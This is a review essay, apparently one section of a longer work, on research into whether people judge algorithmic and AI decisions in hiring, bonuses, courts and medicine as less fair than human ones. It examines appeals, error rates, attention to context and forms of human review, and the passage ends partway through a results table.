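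"Human" tasks may also differ from "mechanical" ones by calling for empathy, carrying higher stakes, or seeming like decisions a person should take responsibility for. Esch and colleagues acknowledge that a single scale from human to mechanical can't separate these features. An experiment could do so by keeping the task the same and varying only how much circumstances matter. Participants might read about a bonus decision at a company where everyone worked all twelve months, or at one where many employees had been on sick leave. The gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions should be wider at the second company if people object to algorithms for missing context, but about the same at both if people just think bonuses are a matter for humans.

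## Do people fear errors, or how they are treated?

People who complain that an algorithm ignored their circumstances may fear a wrong decision, as Newman and colleagues argue. They may instead mind being overlooked even when the decision is right, which is the relational view. Researchers can't distinguish these two complaints using questionnaires about individualized consideration.

The two explanations make different predictions about how much people want an appeal as a system's error rate changes. Suppose a hiring system wrongly rejects 10 per cent of qualified applicants, and an appeal to a human reverses half of those rejections. The appeal helps 5 of every 100 qualified applicants. If the system wrongly rejects 30 per cent, the same appeal helps 15. People who want an appeal only because it corrects mistakes should want it about three times as much from the worse system. People who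 want it because it shows that the employer is willing to listen have no such reason to care about the error rate.

If people object to algorithms only because they fear mistakes, their wish for a human decision maker or an appeal should also fade as mistakes become rare. Their willingness to give up a human for a more accurate algorithm isn't enough to show that mistakes are their only concern, because people may accept treatment they dislike in return for accuracy, just as they put up with rudeness for good pay.

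### Eight choices between hiring systems

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) tested these predictions in a conjoint experiment with 1,919 US job seekers. Each chose eight times which of two hiring systems they would prefer to be evaluated by. The systems varied independently in six features: who decides, how many qualified applicants the system wrongly rejects, and whether it offers an explanation, a human evaluation from the start (an opt-out), human re-review after a rejection (an appeal) and an independent bias audit.

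| Change to the system | Effect on the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +0.287 |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +0.257 |
| 10% of qualified applicants wrongly rejected, instead of 30% | +0.285 |
| Appeal available | +0.156 |
| Opt-out available | +0.129 |
| Meaningful explanation given | +0.128 |
| Independent bias audit available | +0.068 |

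An effect of 0.156 is 15.6 percentage points. The two arrangements with a human had a combined effect of 27.2 points, statistically indistinguishable from the effect of cutting wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 per cent.

One of the pairs shows how much accuracy people may give up for a human decision and an explanation. In System A, the AI decided alone, wrongly rejected 10 per cent of qualified applicants and gave no explanation. In System B, a human decided after suggestions from the AI and applicants got an explanation, but the system wrongly rejected 30 per cent. The two were otherwise the same. People's preference for a human decision-maker almost exactly offsets their preference for A's accuracy, so the explanation makes B the more popular system. If the average effects add up, about 63 per cent of people would choose B.

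Trades like this show that people care about procedure as well as accuracy, but not why. To find out, the researchers looked at whether the value of each feature depended on the error rate.

### The steady value of an appeal

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt used an equivalence test to check whether an appeal has the same effect at every error rate. A non-significant result would not have shown this, because a study can easily miss a real difference. Before looking at the data, they decided that if a feature's effect changed by less than 0.05 as wrongful rejections rose from 10 to 30 per cent, the change was negligible. They then calculated a 90 per cent confidence interval for each change, and a feature passed only if the whole interval lay between −0.05 and +0.05.

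| Feature | Change in its effect as errors rise from 10% to 30% | 90% confidence interval | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | +0.001 | −0.020 to 0.022 | Yes |
| Opt-out | +0.005 | −0.016 to 0.026 | Yes |
| Explanation | +0.010 | −0.011 to 0.030 | Yes |
| Bias audit | +0.012 | −0.009 to 0.032 | Yes |
| Human involvement | −0.046 | −0.067 to −0.025 | No |

The appeal matters most here because its purpose is to correct wrongful rejections. An audit checks for differences between groups, and an explanation doesn't reverse a decision.

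By a rough calculation, error correction alone doesn't explain the value people placed on an appeal. Cutting wrongful rejections by 20 percentage points was worth 0.285, or about 0.014 per point. If people value a corrected rejection as much as one that never happened, an appeal that corrects half of the mistakes should be worth about 0.07 at the lowest error rate and 0.21 at the highest. The observed value was 0.15 at both. An appeal that corrects every mistake should be worth about 0.14 at the lowest error rate, close to the observed value, but about 0.43 at the highest.

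People could still want the appeal only to correct mistakes. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt point out that applicants may doubt that appeals work at an employer whose system makes many errors. That doubt is reasonable, but it would have to grow at just the right pace to offset the higher error rate. If people expect an appeal to correct 60 per cent of mistakes when the error rate is 10 per cent, they would have to expect it to correct only 20 per cent when the error rate is 30 per cent. The researchers also suggest that people may take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system makes fewer errors than its stated rate.

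A simpler possibility is that people did not combine the features. Someone comparing two columns of six features may count the good points in each, giving credit for an appeal without considering how many mistakes there are to appeal against. The participants would then have judged the systems much as the bonus formula scores employees, by counting each fact separately. In a check after the choices, 92 per cent correctly identified that the error rate had varied, but they may not have used it to judge the value of an appeal.

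People valued the opt-out, the right to ask for a human evaluation from the start, almost equally whether an AI would otherwise decide alone or a human would decide anyway. The difference was only 0.0003, although the right should matter more when an AI would decide alone. This gives some reason to suspect that people were counting features rather than considering what each one would do, though they may instead have wanted an evaluation with no AI involvement. If they were counting features, the steady value they placed on the appeal is weaker evidence of their motives than it seems.

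### What the human adds

Human involvement failed the equivalence test, but its advantage over AI deciding alone was smallest at the highest error rate. The advantage was 0.285 when the system wrongly rejected 10 per cent of qualified applicants, 0.289 at 20 per cent and 0.239 at 30 per cent. If people wanted a human mainly to catch mistakes, it should have grown as errors increased.

Whether the preference for systems with a human really shrank as errors rose depends on the statistical model. In the main analysis, which measures the preference in percentage points, the decline is clearly larger than chance would produce. In a logit model, which uses odds, the change is not significant (p = 0.21). The published averages suggest why the results differ. At the lowest error rate, people chose AI-only systems about 45 per cent of the time and systems with a human about 74 per cent. At the highest,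 the figures were about 20 and 44 per cent. The gap narrowed in percentage points, but at both error rates, including a human made the odds of a system being chosen a little over three times as high. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt sensibly avoid concluding that people value a human less as errors rise.

If there is a real decline, people may blame humans more than algorithms for errors. *Governing algorithmic decisions* (Waldman and Martin, 2022) found that the same errors damaged the perceived legitimacy of human decision makers more than that of algorithms. It also found that adding a human to an algorithmic process made it seem more legitimate, even when significant errors were likely.

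Comparing the two kinds of human involvement is more informative. A human can correct the AI's wrongful rejections when the AI only makes suggestions, but not when it screens applicants first, because the human never sees the people it rejects. If people want a human to correct the AI's mistakes, they should strongly prefer that the AI only make suggestions, especially when errors are common. But they preferred this by only 0.030, and the margin barely changed with the error rate. The analysis was exploratory, and many participants may not have worked out the difference, but applicants still seem to greatly value having a human involved, even one who can't correct the AI's wrongful rejections.

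Unfamiliarity with AI evaluation doesn't seem to explain the preference for a human either. About three-quarters of the participants said that an AI had evaluated them before. Their preference for a human measured 0.269, compared with 0.282 among the other participants, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Does accuracy satisfy people?

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach tested the fear of errors more directly, by asking people how accurate they expected a decision to be. Among their 1,598 American participants, the average fairness rating was 4.89 out of 7 when a human decided and 4.64 when a machine did. Average expected accuracy was 4.90 for the human and 4.83 for the machine, with no detectable difference between them. People who expected more accuracy did consider the procedure fairer, but the fairness gap between human and machine stayed about the same size after controlling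 for expected accuracy.

This is good evidence that people can think an algorithm less fair without thinking it less accurate, but it doesn't rule out every worry about mistakes. The accuracy question was about estimates such as a pupil's chance of graduating, and someone can trust those in general but fear a mistake about a pupil with unusual circumstances. Participants who read about the machine also learned that no human could override its decision, so they may have been objecting to the lack of any remedy for its mistakes.

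Beliefs about performance mattered more in the experiment by Bansak and Paulson. With performance held equal, participants favoured the human by 7.6 percentage points for pretrial release and 4.3 points for loans. But those who believed that algorithms are both fairer and more effective in the real world chose the algorithm 56 per cent of the time for release and 54 per cent for loans. Those who believed the same about humans chose the human 63 and 59 per cent of the time. If these beliefs outweighed the stated performance figures, part of the preference for humans is about accuracy. Alternatively, people who dislike algorithms for other reasons may tell researchers that algorithms perform badly.

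On average, people would have rated an algorithm and a human equally if the crime rate among defendants released by the algorithm had been 8 percentage points lower than among those released by the human. So greater accuracy can make up for the lack of a human, as it did for the job seekers, but this doesn't show whether people would still miss the human.

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies, with 2,475 participants in total, on how much it matters that people can understand how an AI reaches its decisions. In one study, 261 Americans rated the importance of this for systems that were 60, 70, 80 or 90 per cent accurate, in uses such as hiring and allocating vaccines. Importance averaged at least 3.72 out of 5 at every level of accuracy, and fell only slightly as accuracy rose.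 If people wanted to understand an AI only to catch its mistakes, they should have cared much less about understanding the 90 per cent accurate system, which makes a quarter as many mistakes as the 60 per cent accurate one.

In two further studies, participants moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but "not at all accurate". The average answers were 0.36 and 0.32 points to the accuracy side of the midpoint. Participants favoured accuracy more strongly when the stakes were high or resources were scarce, although the same conditions made people care more about explanations when they considered explanations alone.

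The preference for accuracy is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Both averages are only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, and a completely inaccurate AI is useless even if people can explain it well. Participants also read a definition of accuracy that mentioned mistakes, which Nussberger and colleagues think may have made accuracy seem more important.

The preference also depends on what the AI is for. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two citizens' juries in Britain, each with 18 members who deliberated for five days. The jurors favoured accuracy in healthcare, but elsewhere they valued explainability as much or more, partly because explanations help people learn and improve their future prospects. A person could want this practical benefit even from a system that is always right.

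### Being heard too late

A 1990 experiment by Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley separated the two motives by varying when students could give their views on a goal for a piece of work. Some could speak before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, when it was too late to change it, and others had no say. Students who spoke too late still considered the procedure fairer than students with no say did, and those who spoke before the goal was set considered it fairest.

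Error correction doesn't easily explain why speaking helped even when it was too late to change the goal. But speaking in time helped more, which suggests that people also want to influence the result. Beliefs about control accounted for some, but not all, of the effect of having a say. Because a person set the goal, the experiment can't show that people would feel heard by an algorithm, or by an employer that files their comments after an algorithm has decided.

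People also seem to care more about an appeal when they have something to gain from it. In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (2022), Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman had people rate the legitimacy of companies' algorithmic decisions on a scale from −100 to 100. Decisions with a bad outcome averaged −4.07 when no appeal was mentioned and 17.89 when there was one. Decisions with a good outcome averaged 33.23 without an appeal and 35.83 with one. The ratings with and without an appeal came from separate surveys, so some of the rise may have other causes, but it was much larger for bad outcomes.

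This can be reconciled with the job-seeker experiment, because Martin and Waldman varied whether the person in the story won or lost, while Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt varied how often the system makes mistakes and never told participants their own result. A rejected applicant has a use for an appeal even if the system is usually right. The applicant may also want reassurance that the employer takes them seriously, which someone who got the job already has. The finding therefore fits both explanations, although it makes it unlikely that people value an appeal purely as a courtesy.

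### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The job-seeker experiment is the best test so far of whether people want safeguards only to correct errors, and its results count against that idea. But they don't show that people want respect instead, because Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt measured neither feelings of respect nor beliefs about how much context each system considered. They note that concern for standing, concern for dignity and distrust of unaccountable systems would all produce the same pattern. A wish for some control might also produce it. In 2018, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the adjustment allowed was too small to improve them much.

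The choices were also hypothetical, and participants could not reject both systems or stay with an existing one. Choosing a feature required nothing more of them, whereas a real appeal takes time and may fail. The lowest error rate was 10 per cent, so even the most accurate system left people with errors to fear. People might stop valuing an appeal if wrongful rejections became very rare, but the experiment did not test this.

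A better test would vary accuracy and consideration separately, in a decision that matters to the participants. Researchers could hire people for a short paid job, invite everyone to explain anything that had affected their work, and then award bonuses. The evaluator would use the explanations in one version and ignore them in another. Researchers would then tell participants whether an independent check had found their bonus correct. Some people whose explanations were ignored would learn that they had still received the right amount, and some whose explanations were used would learn that they had not. If people care only about errors, their fairness ratings should depend only on whether the bonus was correct. If they care only about treatment, their ratings should depend only on whether the evaluator used their explanation.

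Participants would also need to say how accurate they expected the evaluation to be and how respectful it felt, preferably before learning the result of the check. Another group could have an appeal that they knew could not change the bonus, but a person would read their explanation and reply. Running every version with a human evaluator and with an algorithm would show whether people rate algorithms as less fair because of the same concern that makes them value an appeal.

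## Is an AI that takes in context judged fairer?

If people rate algorithms as less fair because algorithms miss context, an AI that takes context into account should narrow the gap between its fairness ratings and a human's. A rise in the AI's ratings isn't enough to support this explanation, because people also think better of a human who considers their circumstances.

Suppose the employee who was on sick leave adds a paragraph about it to the bonus form. The system may never receive the paragraph, which is a problem of access. It may receive the paragraph but fail to account for how three months of leave change the meaning of a sales score of 70, which is a problem of ability. Or it may account for the leave correctly and the employee may still not believe it did. Perceived fairness depends on that belief because the employee can't see what the system did. When Newman and colleagues described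 algorithms with richer inputs, they mostly told people about access, and the gap did not close.

### What current systems read

Older scoring models, like the bonus formula, work from a fixed set of columns. A language model can read ordinary text, so it can relate the paragraph about sick leave to the sales figure and ask a question about it. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) traces this change in recruitment, from programs that matched a candidate's profile with a job's to prototypes that combine CVs, interview transcripts and recruiters' comments. The systems companies use in practice often keep keyword searches and hard filters alongside the newer models. If a filter rejects everyone with a gap in employment, the language model may never read the reason for the gap.

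A system can also process an applicant's explanation but have no way to use it as the applicant intended. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used commercial tool that scores recorded interviews. A language model processes the transcript of each answer, and a second model, trained on more than 125,000 interviews, converts the result into scores from 0 to 5 for communication and for competencies such as adaptability. The tool does not receive the applicant's CV. If an applicant mentions an illness in an answer, this can affect only those scores. The professional recruiters in the study used the same criteria, so they had little more room to allow for an illness.

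Courts have changed less. According to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), most of the tools that courts use to assess the risk of reoffending appear to rest on older statistical methods. The Public Safety Assessment, a prominent American example, calculates its scores from nine factors. Remorse is not one of them, so a defendant would be right to think that the tool ignores it, but the judge, who makes the final decision, can see signs of remorse and may take them into account. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that judges also notice things that predict very little, such as demeanour, so having more information does not guarantee a better prediction.

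### Personalized medicine

The clearest evidence that changing people's beliefs can close the gap comes from medicine. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, found that people were less willing to use medical care from an AI than from a human, and would pay less for it. They attribute this to uniqueness neglect, the worry that an AI is less able than a human to account for a person's unique characteristics and circumstances. People who saw themselves as more unusual resisted AI care more strongly. In a mediation analysis, the worry helped explain the resistance.

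The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalized. People then accepted automated care as readily as a human doctor's, according to the Association for Psychological Science. The descriptions used by Newman and colleagues did not have this effect. One possible reason is that they listed the information the algorithm would take in, while "personalized" also implies that the AI can use that information to tailor care to the patient.

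The two sets of experiments also measured different things. Longoni and colleagues mostly studied whether people would use a service, and someone can accept an AI's diagnosis without considering whether its procedure is fair. Patients and doctors also both want the diagnosis to be right, whereas an employee may suspect that the company would rather not pay the bonus. Finally, advertisers use "personalized" to describe better products, so the word may have made the care seem better in general.

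In the medical research, people did not resist AI care when it was for somebody else. This is what one would expect if each person worries about being an exception. But in the workplace research, Newman and colleagues and Chun and colleagues found that people objected to algorithms even when judging how someone else was treated. Objections to algorithms at work probably involve more than uniqueness neglect. People may think that nobody should be judged by a formula, however typical they are.

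In a reply to critics, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) explain that people resist medical AI when all else is equal, and weigh this resistance against other considerations.

### Job interviews with an AI that asks follow-up questions

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, report a much larger test with real applicants. PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm hiring customer service staff in the Philippines, randomly assigned 40,103 applications to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter. Another 13,396 applicants could choose between the two. The agent used a language model to hold a spoken conversation and followed the same guide as the recruiters, including their strategies for follow-up questions. It told applicants at the start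 that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would review the interview and make the decision.

Applicants in the two main groups gave similar ratings for the fairness of their interview (p = 0.68) and for how far the interviewer valued their time. The second result is a little surprising on the relational view. Applicants found the AI interviews less natural. About 3 per cent of those interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with about 6 per cent of those interviewed by a human.

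The survey was large enough for the similar fairness ratings to be informative. About 1,800 people in the AI group and 350 in the human group answered the question about discrimination. If about as many answered the question about fairness, a difference between the groups of more than about d = 0.14 in either direction is unlikely. A difference of that size would be half the average gap in procedural justice that Moritz reports for personnel decisions.

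However, only 14 per cent of the people invited to take the survey completed it. In 5 per cent of the AI interviews with a transcript, the applicant refused to go on talking to an AI, and people who felt that way may also have been less likely to answer the survey. Jabarian and Henkel checked whether applicants gave more favourable answers while still waiting for a decision, and found no sign that they did.

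Of the applicants who chose an interviewer, 78 per cent chose the AI. Convenience probably explains much of the contrast with *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed*, in which about the same share wanted a human. The AI could interview people at any time, including as soon as they got the invitation. Applicants who did not choose promptly also got a call from the AI agent, which explained how it worked before asking which interviewer they wanted. Even among survey respondents who expected AI to affect them badly at work, 65 per cent chose the AI interviewer.

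The AI seems to have gathered information well. Half of its interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the recruiters', and the people it interviewed were 12 per cent more likely to get a job offer. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report that the AI's interviews were more consistent than the recruiters' but still responsive to individual applicants. An interviewer that manages both would ease the conflict between consistency and attention to context.

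For the dispute about context, the main limitation is that a human made the decision in both groups, so applicants had good reason to believe that a person would weigh whatever they told the AI. The experiment therefore suggests that people don't find it unfair to explain themselves to a machine, but not that they would trust the machine to judge the explanation. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the follow-up questions, because no group talked to an AI that couldn't respond to what they said.

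### Answers that nobody hears until later

In a field experiment, Avery and colleagues advertised real technology jobs in the United States and invited 2,535 applicants to record answers to five standard questions. They told about half that an AI would evaluate the recording and the rest that the hiring team would.

Naming the AI lowered the completion rate by about 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.170). The true drop might be as large as six or seven points, but that is still much smaller than the effect of the recorded format. Only 40 per cent of the people asked for a recording completed it, compared with 68 per cent of the 94 people invited to a live Zoom interview.

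The live interviewer read out the same five questions and had instructions not to deviate from them. Applicants on Zoom therefore had no more chance of a follow-up question than those who made a recording, but they could not have known this when they decided whether to take part, and may have expected a conversation.

Avery and colleagues also showed each of 606 people with suitable skills one of the two invitations. Average perceived fairness was 7.84 out of 10 for the live interview and 6.64 for the recorded one, and people who thought the process fairer were more willing to complete it. But those shown the recorded-interview invitation also thought the employer had invited more applicants (35 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for the live interview), which made their own chances look worse. Completion rates in the field experiment are an even less direct measure of perceived fairness,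 since someone who needs a job may put up with a process they consider unfair.

These results suggest that applicants mind talking to nobody more than they mind having an AI score their answers afterwards. An AI that holds a conversation might remove much of that objection, as the results from the Philippines also suggest. But applicants still have to take part for the AI to have any context to work with. In the hiring experiments in *Better Together* (2025), an AI asked follow-up questions and summarized the answers for recruiters, but only about a quarter of the invited applicants completed the 30-to-40-minute interview.

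### Applicants who expect to be understood

Some applicants now assume that an AI can understand them, and complain when it doesn't. For *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little*, Sakib, Rayasam and Dey (2026) analysed more than 18,000 Reddit posts, comments and replies about automated job interviews and interviewed 17 people who had experience of them. Employers had described the systems as "AI-based" or "conversational", and several applicants expected something like ChatGPT but got a fixed list of questions. One non-native English speaker concluded that the software could not be using a modern language model, because ChatGPT understood their accent and the interview software did not.

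These applicants thought a computer could have taken in what they said, but that this employer had chosen one that didn't. That is almost the reverse of the belief Newman and colleagues described. The applicants' complaint sounds more like the relational view, because they took a limitation that people once blamed on technology as a sign that the employer had made little effort.

A more capable system did not always make applicants feel heard. One applicant, whose interviewer had been advertised as using a language model, said "it still felt like no one was listening". Another received polished feedback but suspected that the employer had decided the outcome before the interview. The applicants had no way to tell whether the systems had used or ignored their answers. Complaints on Reddit and 17 interviews can't show how common such experiences are, but they show that people may doubt a system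 considered their answers even when it had access to them and was able to use them.

In *Skin-Deep Bias* (Lau, Stark and colleagues, 2026), 215 participants had a simulated job interview with a realistic avatar that used a language model to respond to them. It greeted them by name, could refer to what they had said, and asked for more when an answer was unclear or very short. Participants rated their trust in it at about 5.5 out of 7. The same avatar then rejected all of them in a recorded video, regardless of their answers. Average ratings of the outcome's fairness ranged from 2.6 to 2.9 out of 5, depending on which avatar each group had met.

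The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the avatar's apparent race and sex affected these ratings. People rated the outcome about 0.3 points less fair when the avatar matched either their race or their sex than when it matched both or neither. A pattern this strong would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time, and theories of group loyalty do not predict it, so it needs replication. Still, it suggests that giving an AI a face to make it more personal can give people new reasons to be suspicious of it.

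The contrast between high trust ratings and later low fairness ratings is hard to interpret because the two measure different things and participants were rejected in between. The study also had no human interviewer or scripted avatar for comparison, so it can't show whether responsiveness made the process seem fairer. Responsiveness may have raised some participants' hopes too high. The rejection surprised one participant because the interviewer had praised their answers.

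### Whether the old belief persists

The 2026 experiments with US job seekers and Chinese pupils found that people still often favour a human. But neither result shows that people still believe AI ignores their circumstances, since they could prefer humans for many other reasons. The newer interview studies by Jabarian and Henkel, Avery and colleagues, and Lau and colleagues don't show this either, because they measured reactions to AI without asking whether people thought it would understand how their circumstances affected their record.

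The belief seems to be changing rather than disappearing. Fewer people may assume that a computer can only deal with numbers, but many still doubt that anything they tell it will make a difference. This conclusion is tentative because the evidence for the change comes mostly from a small number of interviews.

A better experiment would vary the decision maker and the use of context independently. An employer could ask every applicant to describe anything that should affect how it reads their record, and then randomly assign a human or an AI to make the first decision. Some applicants would hear nothing about what happens to their statement. Others would learn that the decision maker will not see it, and others that the decision maker will use it. The theories predict different gaps in perceived fairness between the human and the AI:

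| Why people rate AI as less fair | Nothing said about context | Context withheld | Context used |
|---|---|---|---|
| They assume it lacks the context | Gap | Little or no gap | Little or no gap |
| They doubt it can weigh the context | Gap | Little or no gap | Gap |
| They object to it for other reasons | Gap | Gap | Gap |

In the middle column, the human never sees the statement and so has no more context than the AI. If people still rate the human as fairer, missing context can't easily explain the difference. The university experiment by Newman and colleagues came closest to comparing the last two columns, but it was too small to be conclusive.

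Before the decision, applicants would say whether they expected the decision maker to understand their circumstances, and rate the fairness of the process. They would rate it again after learning whether they got the job or interview. Researchers would need to check that the human and the AI adjusted for similar circumstances in similar ways. Otherwise, a difference in the decision makers' abilities could be mistaken for a difference in what applicants believed about them. To avoid harming anyone whose statement was withheld, the employer could reconsider all rejected applicants with their statements before filling the jobs.

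If the usual gap is d = 0.28 and using context halves it, the experiment would need about 1,600 people in each of its six groups, or 9,600 in total, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. Most studies of perceived fairness recruit far fewer people, but PSG Global Solutions interviewed more than 9,600 in three months.

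## Which kinds of human review restore perceived fairness

If an employer can't persuade people to trust an AI to consider their circumstances, it could ask a person to do so instead. *A multi-stage HR-in-the-loop approach* (2025) recommends that humans and AI make selection decisions jointly. This could mean that a recruiter reads every application alongside the AI's comments, or only approves a list of rejections without opening any of the applications.

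Suppose the company in the bonus example brings in a manager but keeps its rule, which gives the employee who was on sick leave a total of 74. The manager's role determines whether he or she can take the sick leave into account.

| What the manager does | Can the manager allow for the sick leave? |
|---|---|
| Decides, with the rule's total as advice | Yes |
| Decides among employees who score at least 80 | No, because this employee never reaches the manager |
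| Adjusts each total by up to 10 per cent | Partly |
| Supervises the rule and can step in | Only after opening this employee's file |
| Reconsiders when an employee objects | Yes, if the employee objects and explains |

A 10 per cent adjustment can raise the total from 74 to 81.4. That is enough if the leave fell in the slack season, when the better estimate was about 80, but not if the employee would have kept selling at the same pace and reached 92.7.

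If people object to algorithms because algorithms miss context, human review should help only when the reviewer sees the relevant facts and can act on them. If people mainly want someone to be answerable for the decision, a distant supervisor might be enough.

### A margin of 10 per cent

Newman and colleagues compared several of these roles in their third experiment. They asked 189 Mechanical Turk workers to read about a company that had just set its end-of-year bonuses, taking into account "a variety of factors". Each person read about one of four arrangements:

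- An algorithm set the bonuses.
- An algorithm set the bonuses, and the human resources team could then move them up or down by as much as 10 per cent.
- The team deliberated and set the bonuses, with the option of considering an algorithm's recommendations.
- The team set the bonuses without an algorithm.

Newman and colleagues expected that letting someone adjust an algorithm's decision would do little to restore perceived fairness. People are more willing to use an algorithm they can adjust themselves, but employees gain no control when someone else adjusts their bonuses. The researchers concluded that people still see an adjustable algorithm as reductionist and therefore unfair, but that an algorithm the team may consult harms perceived fairness much less.

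The published tests don't show whether the adjustment made decisions seem fairer than the algorithm alone did, because each test pools several arrangements. The algorithm alone seemed less fair than the other three arrangements combined (d = 0.40), and the team alone seemed fairer than the other three combined (d = 0.35). The two arrangements led by an algorithm seemed less fair than the two led by people (d = 0.47).

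If the four groups were about equal in size, these figures give the differences between individual arrangements. A group that is 0.40 standard deviations below the average of the other three is 0.30 below the overall average. By the same reasoning, the team alone is 0.27 above it. The third comparison then places the adjustable algorithm 0.17 below and the team with optional advice 0.20 above. These values also reproduce the result of the paper's overall test of the four groups, so the assumption about group size must be roughly right.

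| Comparison | Estimated d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable algorithm over algorithm alone | 0.13 | −0.27 to 0.54 |
| Team with optional advice over adjustable algorithm | 0.37 | −0.03 to 0.78 |
| Team with optional advice over algorithm alone | 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.91 |
| Team alone over team with optional advice | 0.06 | −0.34 to 0.47 |

The experiment therefore supports the claim that people prefer a team with optional advice to an algorithm alone. It doesn't show that a 10 per cent adjustment is useless, because the true benefit could be anywhere from slightly negative to medium-sized. The difference between optional advice and the 10 per cent adjustment could also be due to chance.

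The pattern still fits the context view fairly well. Participants thought the human-led arrangements gave more weight to leadership, attitude and potential, and in a mediation analysis this belief accounted for part of the higher fairness ratings they gave those arrangements. However, the scenario did not include the reason for the adjustments, so some participants may have imagined a manager allowing for an illness and others a manager rewarding a friend.

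### A person who decides with an AI's advice

Most later studies describe a person who makes the decision with an AI's help. People usually consider this fairer than leaving the decision to the AI, and Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt report that Kern and colleagues found the same in 2022. How fair people consider it compared with a human working alone varies a great deal. The table gives average fairness ratings from three experiments, each with its own scale.

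| | AI alone | Human with AI | Human alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening CVs (0 to 10) | 3.79 | 4.97 | 7.95 |
| Bail and sentencing (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 3.35 | 3.44 |
| Policing, schools and refugees (1 to 7) | 4.64 | 5.20 | 4.89 |

Human review closed 28 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness in the first experiment and about 60 per cent in the second. In the third, people thought the human and the AI together were fairer than either alone.

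In the CV experiment, from *Applicants’ Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-driven Hiring Procedures* (Lavanchy, Reichert and colleagues, 2023), people imagined applying for a suitable job where a hiring manager, an algorithm, or a manager assisted by an algorithm would screen the CVs. The difference in perceived fairness between the algorithm and the manager was very large (d of about 1.8), more than six times the average that Moritz reports for personnel decisions. One likely reason is that the algorithm was described as selecting people "without any intervention from the hiring manager". The final sample of 249 excluded 160 people who had failed attention checks, but including them gave similar results.

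It is also unclear what participants thought the assisted manager would do. The paper describes this condition as a manager "assisted by a computer algorithm", but interprets the result as being about a human who chooses from a list of applicants that the algorithm has drawn up. The difference matters for an applicant with an unusual CV, whom the algorithm could leave off the list. Ratings of the assisted manager varied more than those of the manager alone (standard deviations of 3.01 and 1.85), perhaps because some participants pictured a helpful summary and others a filter.

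Three further experiments by Lavanchy and colleagues compared only a manager and an algorithm, but they give some idea of what a human might add. In one, with 282 people, the average fairness rating was 3.48 for the algorithm and 7.24 for the manager. The belief that the evaluator could identify an applicant's unique characteristics accounted for 48 per cent of this gap in a standard mediation analysis and 31 per cent with a more conservative method. In another, with 272 people, applicants rated the algorithm as less fair than the manager whether or not they were shortlisted. Those who were shortlisted rated the algorithm 5.11 and the manager 7.30.

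The last experiment was designed to change the belief about unique characteristics. Some of the 270 participants read that the algorithm, or the manager, could understand "the meaning and nuances" of a CV and used information about existing employees' performance. This seemed to raise the algorithm's rating relative to the manager's by 1.1 points, partly because the manager's rating fell, but the result was not quite significant (p = 0.063). People may have preferred a recruiter who simply reads their CV to one trained to match them against the current staff.

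The results on judges come from Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,800 Americans, with about equal numbers of Black, Hispanic and White participants. Half read about a judge's bail decision and half about a sentencing decision. The judge relied on expertise alone, combined it with an AI tool, or relied fully on the tool.

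A judge was formally responsible in all three versions, so the row labelled "AI alone" describes a judge who defers completely to the AI. Participants rated procedural justice lowest for this judge (3.21, compared with 3.44 for the judge who used only expertise, d = 0.43). Having a human in the role evidently isn't enough if that person doesn't appear to think about the case. Participants may even have disliked this judge more than they would an AI, because the judge may seem to be neglecting the job.

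The ratings probably understate how differently people saw the judges, because only one of the four questions in the procedural justice scale was about the judge in the story. The other three were about judges in general. Participants also chose words to describe the judge, with each positive word scored +1 and each negative word −1. On this measure, the judge who used both expertise and AI (5.59 on average) scored much closer to the judge who used only expertise (7.20) than to the judge who relied fully on AI (1.41).

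In their comments, some participants accepted AI as long as the judge's own reasoning came first. One objected that AI "does not allow for decisions based on mitigating or aggravating circumstances", which is similar to the complaint about missing context. Fine and colleagues suggest that Black participants may be more open to AI because it could limit biased discretion. Black participants gave somewhat higher ratings of procedural justice overall, but the effect of AI did not clearly depend on race (p = 0.087), and the pattern differed between bail and sentencing.

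Not every study of judges finds that AI advice lowers perceived fairness. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite a 2018 study by Simmons in which about 600 people saw no difference in the fairness of bail decisions whether or not the judge used a "computer program". In Nagtegaal's research on public employees, fairness ratings for a human and an algorithm together fell between the ratings for each alone, and were not detectably lower than the human's.

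### When two assessments seem better than one

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach were much more explicit about what the human does. With high human involvement, an official always analyses the case personally before deciding and never relies on the algorithm alone. With low involvement, the official usually follows the algorithm and only sometimes analyses the case. In both, the official can overrule the algorithm. Each of the 1,598 participants read about one arrangement in three settings: identifying areas at risk of violent crime, admitting pupils to a school, and placing refugees where they are likely to find work.

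| | Machine alone | Low human involvement | High human involvement | Human alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policing | 4.50 | 4.74 | 5.02 | 4.51 |
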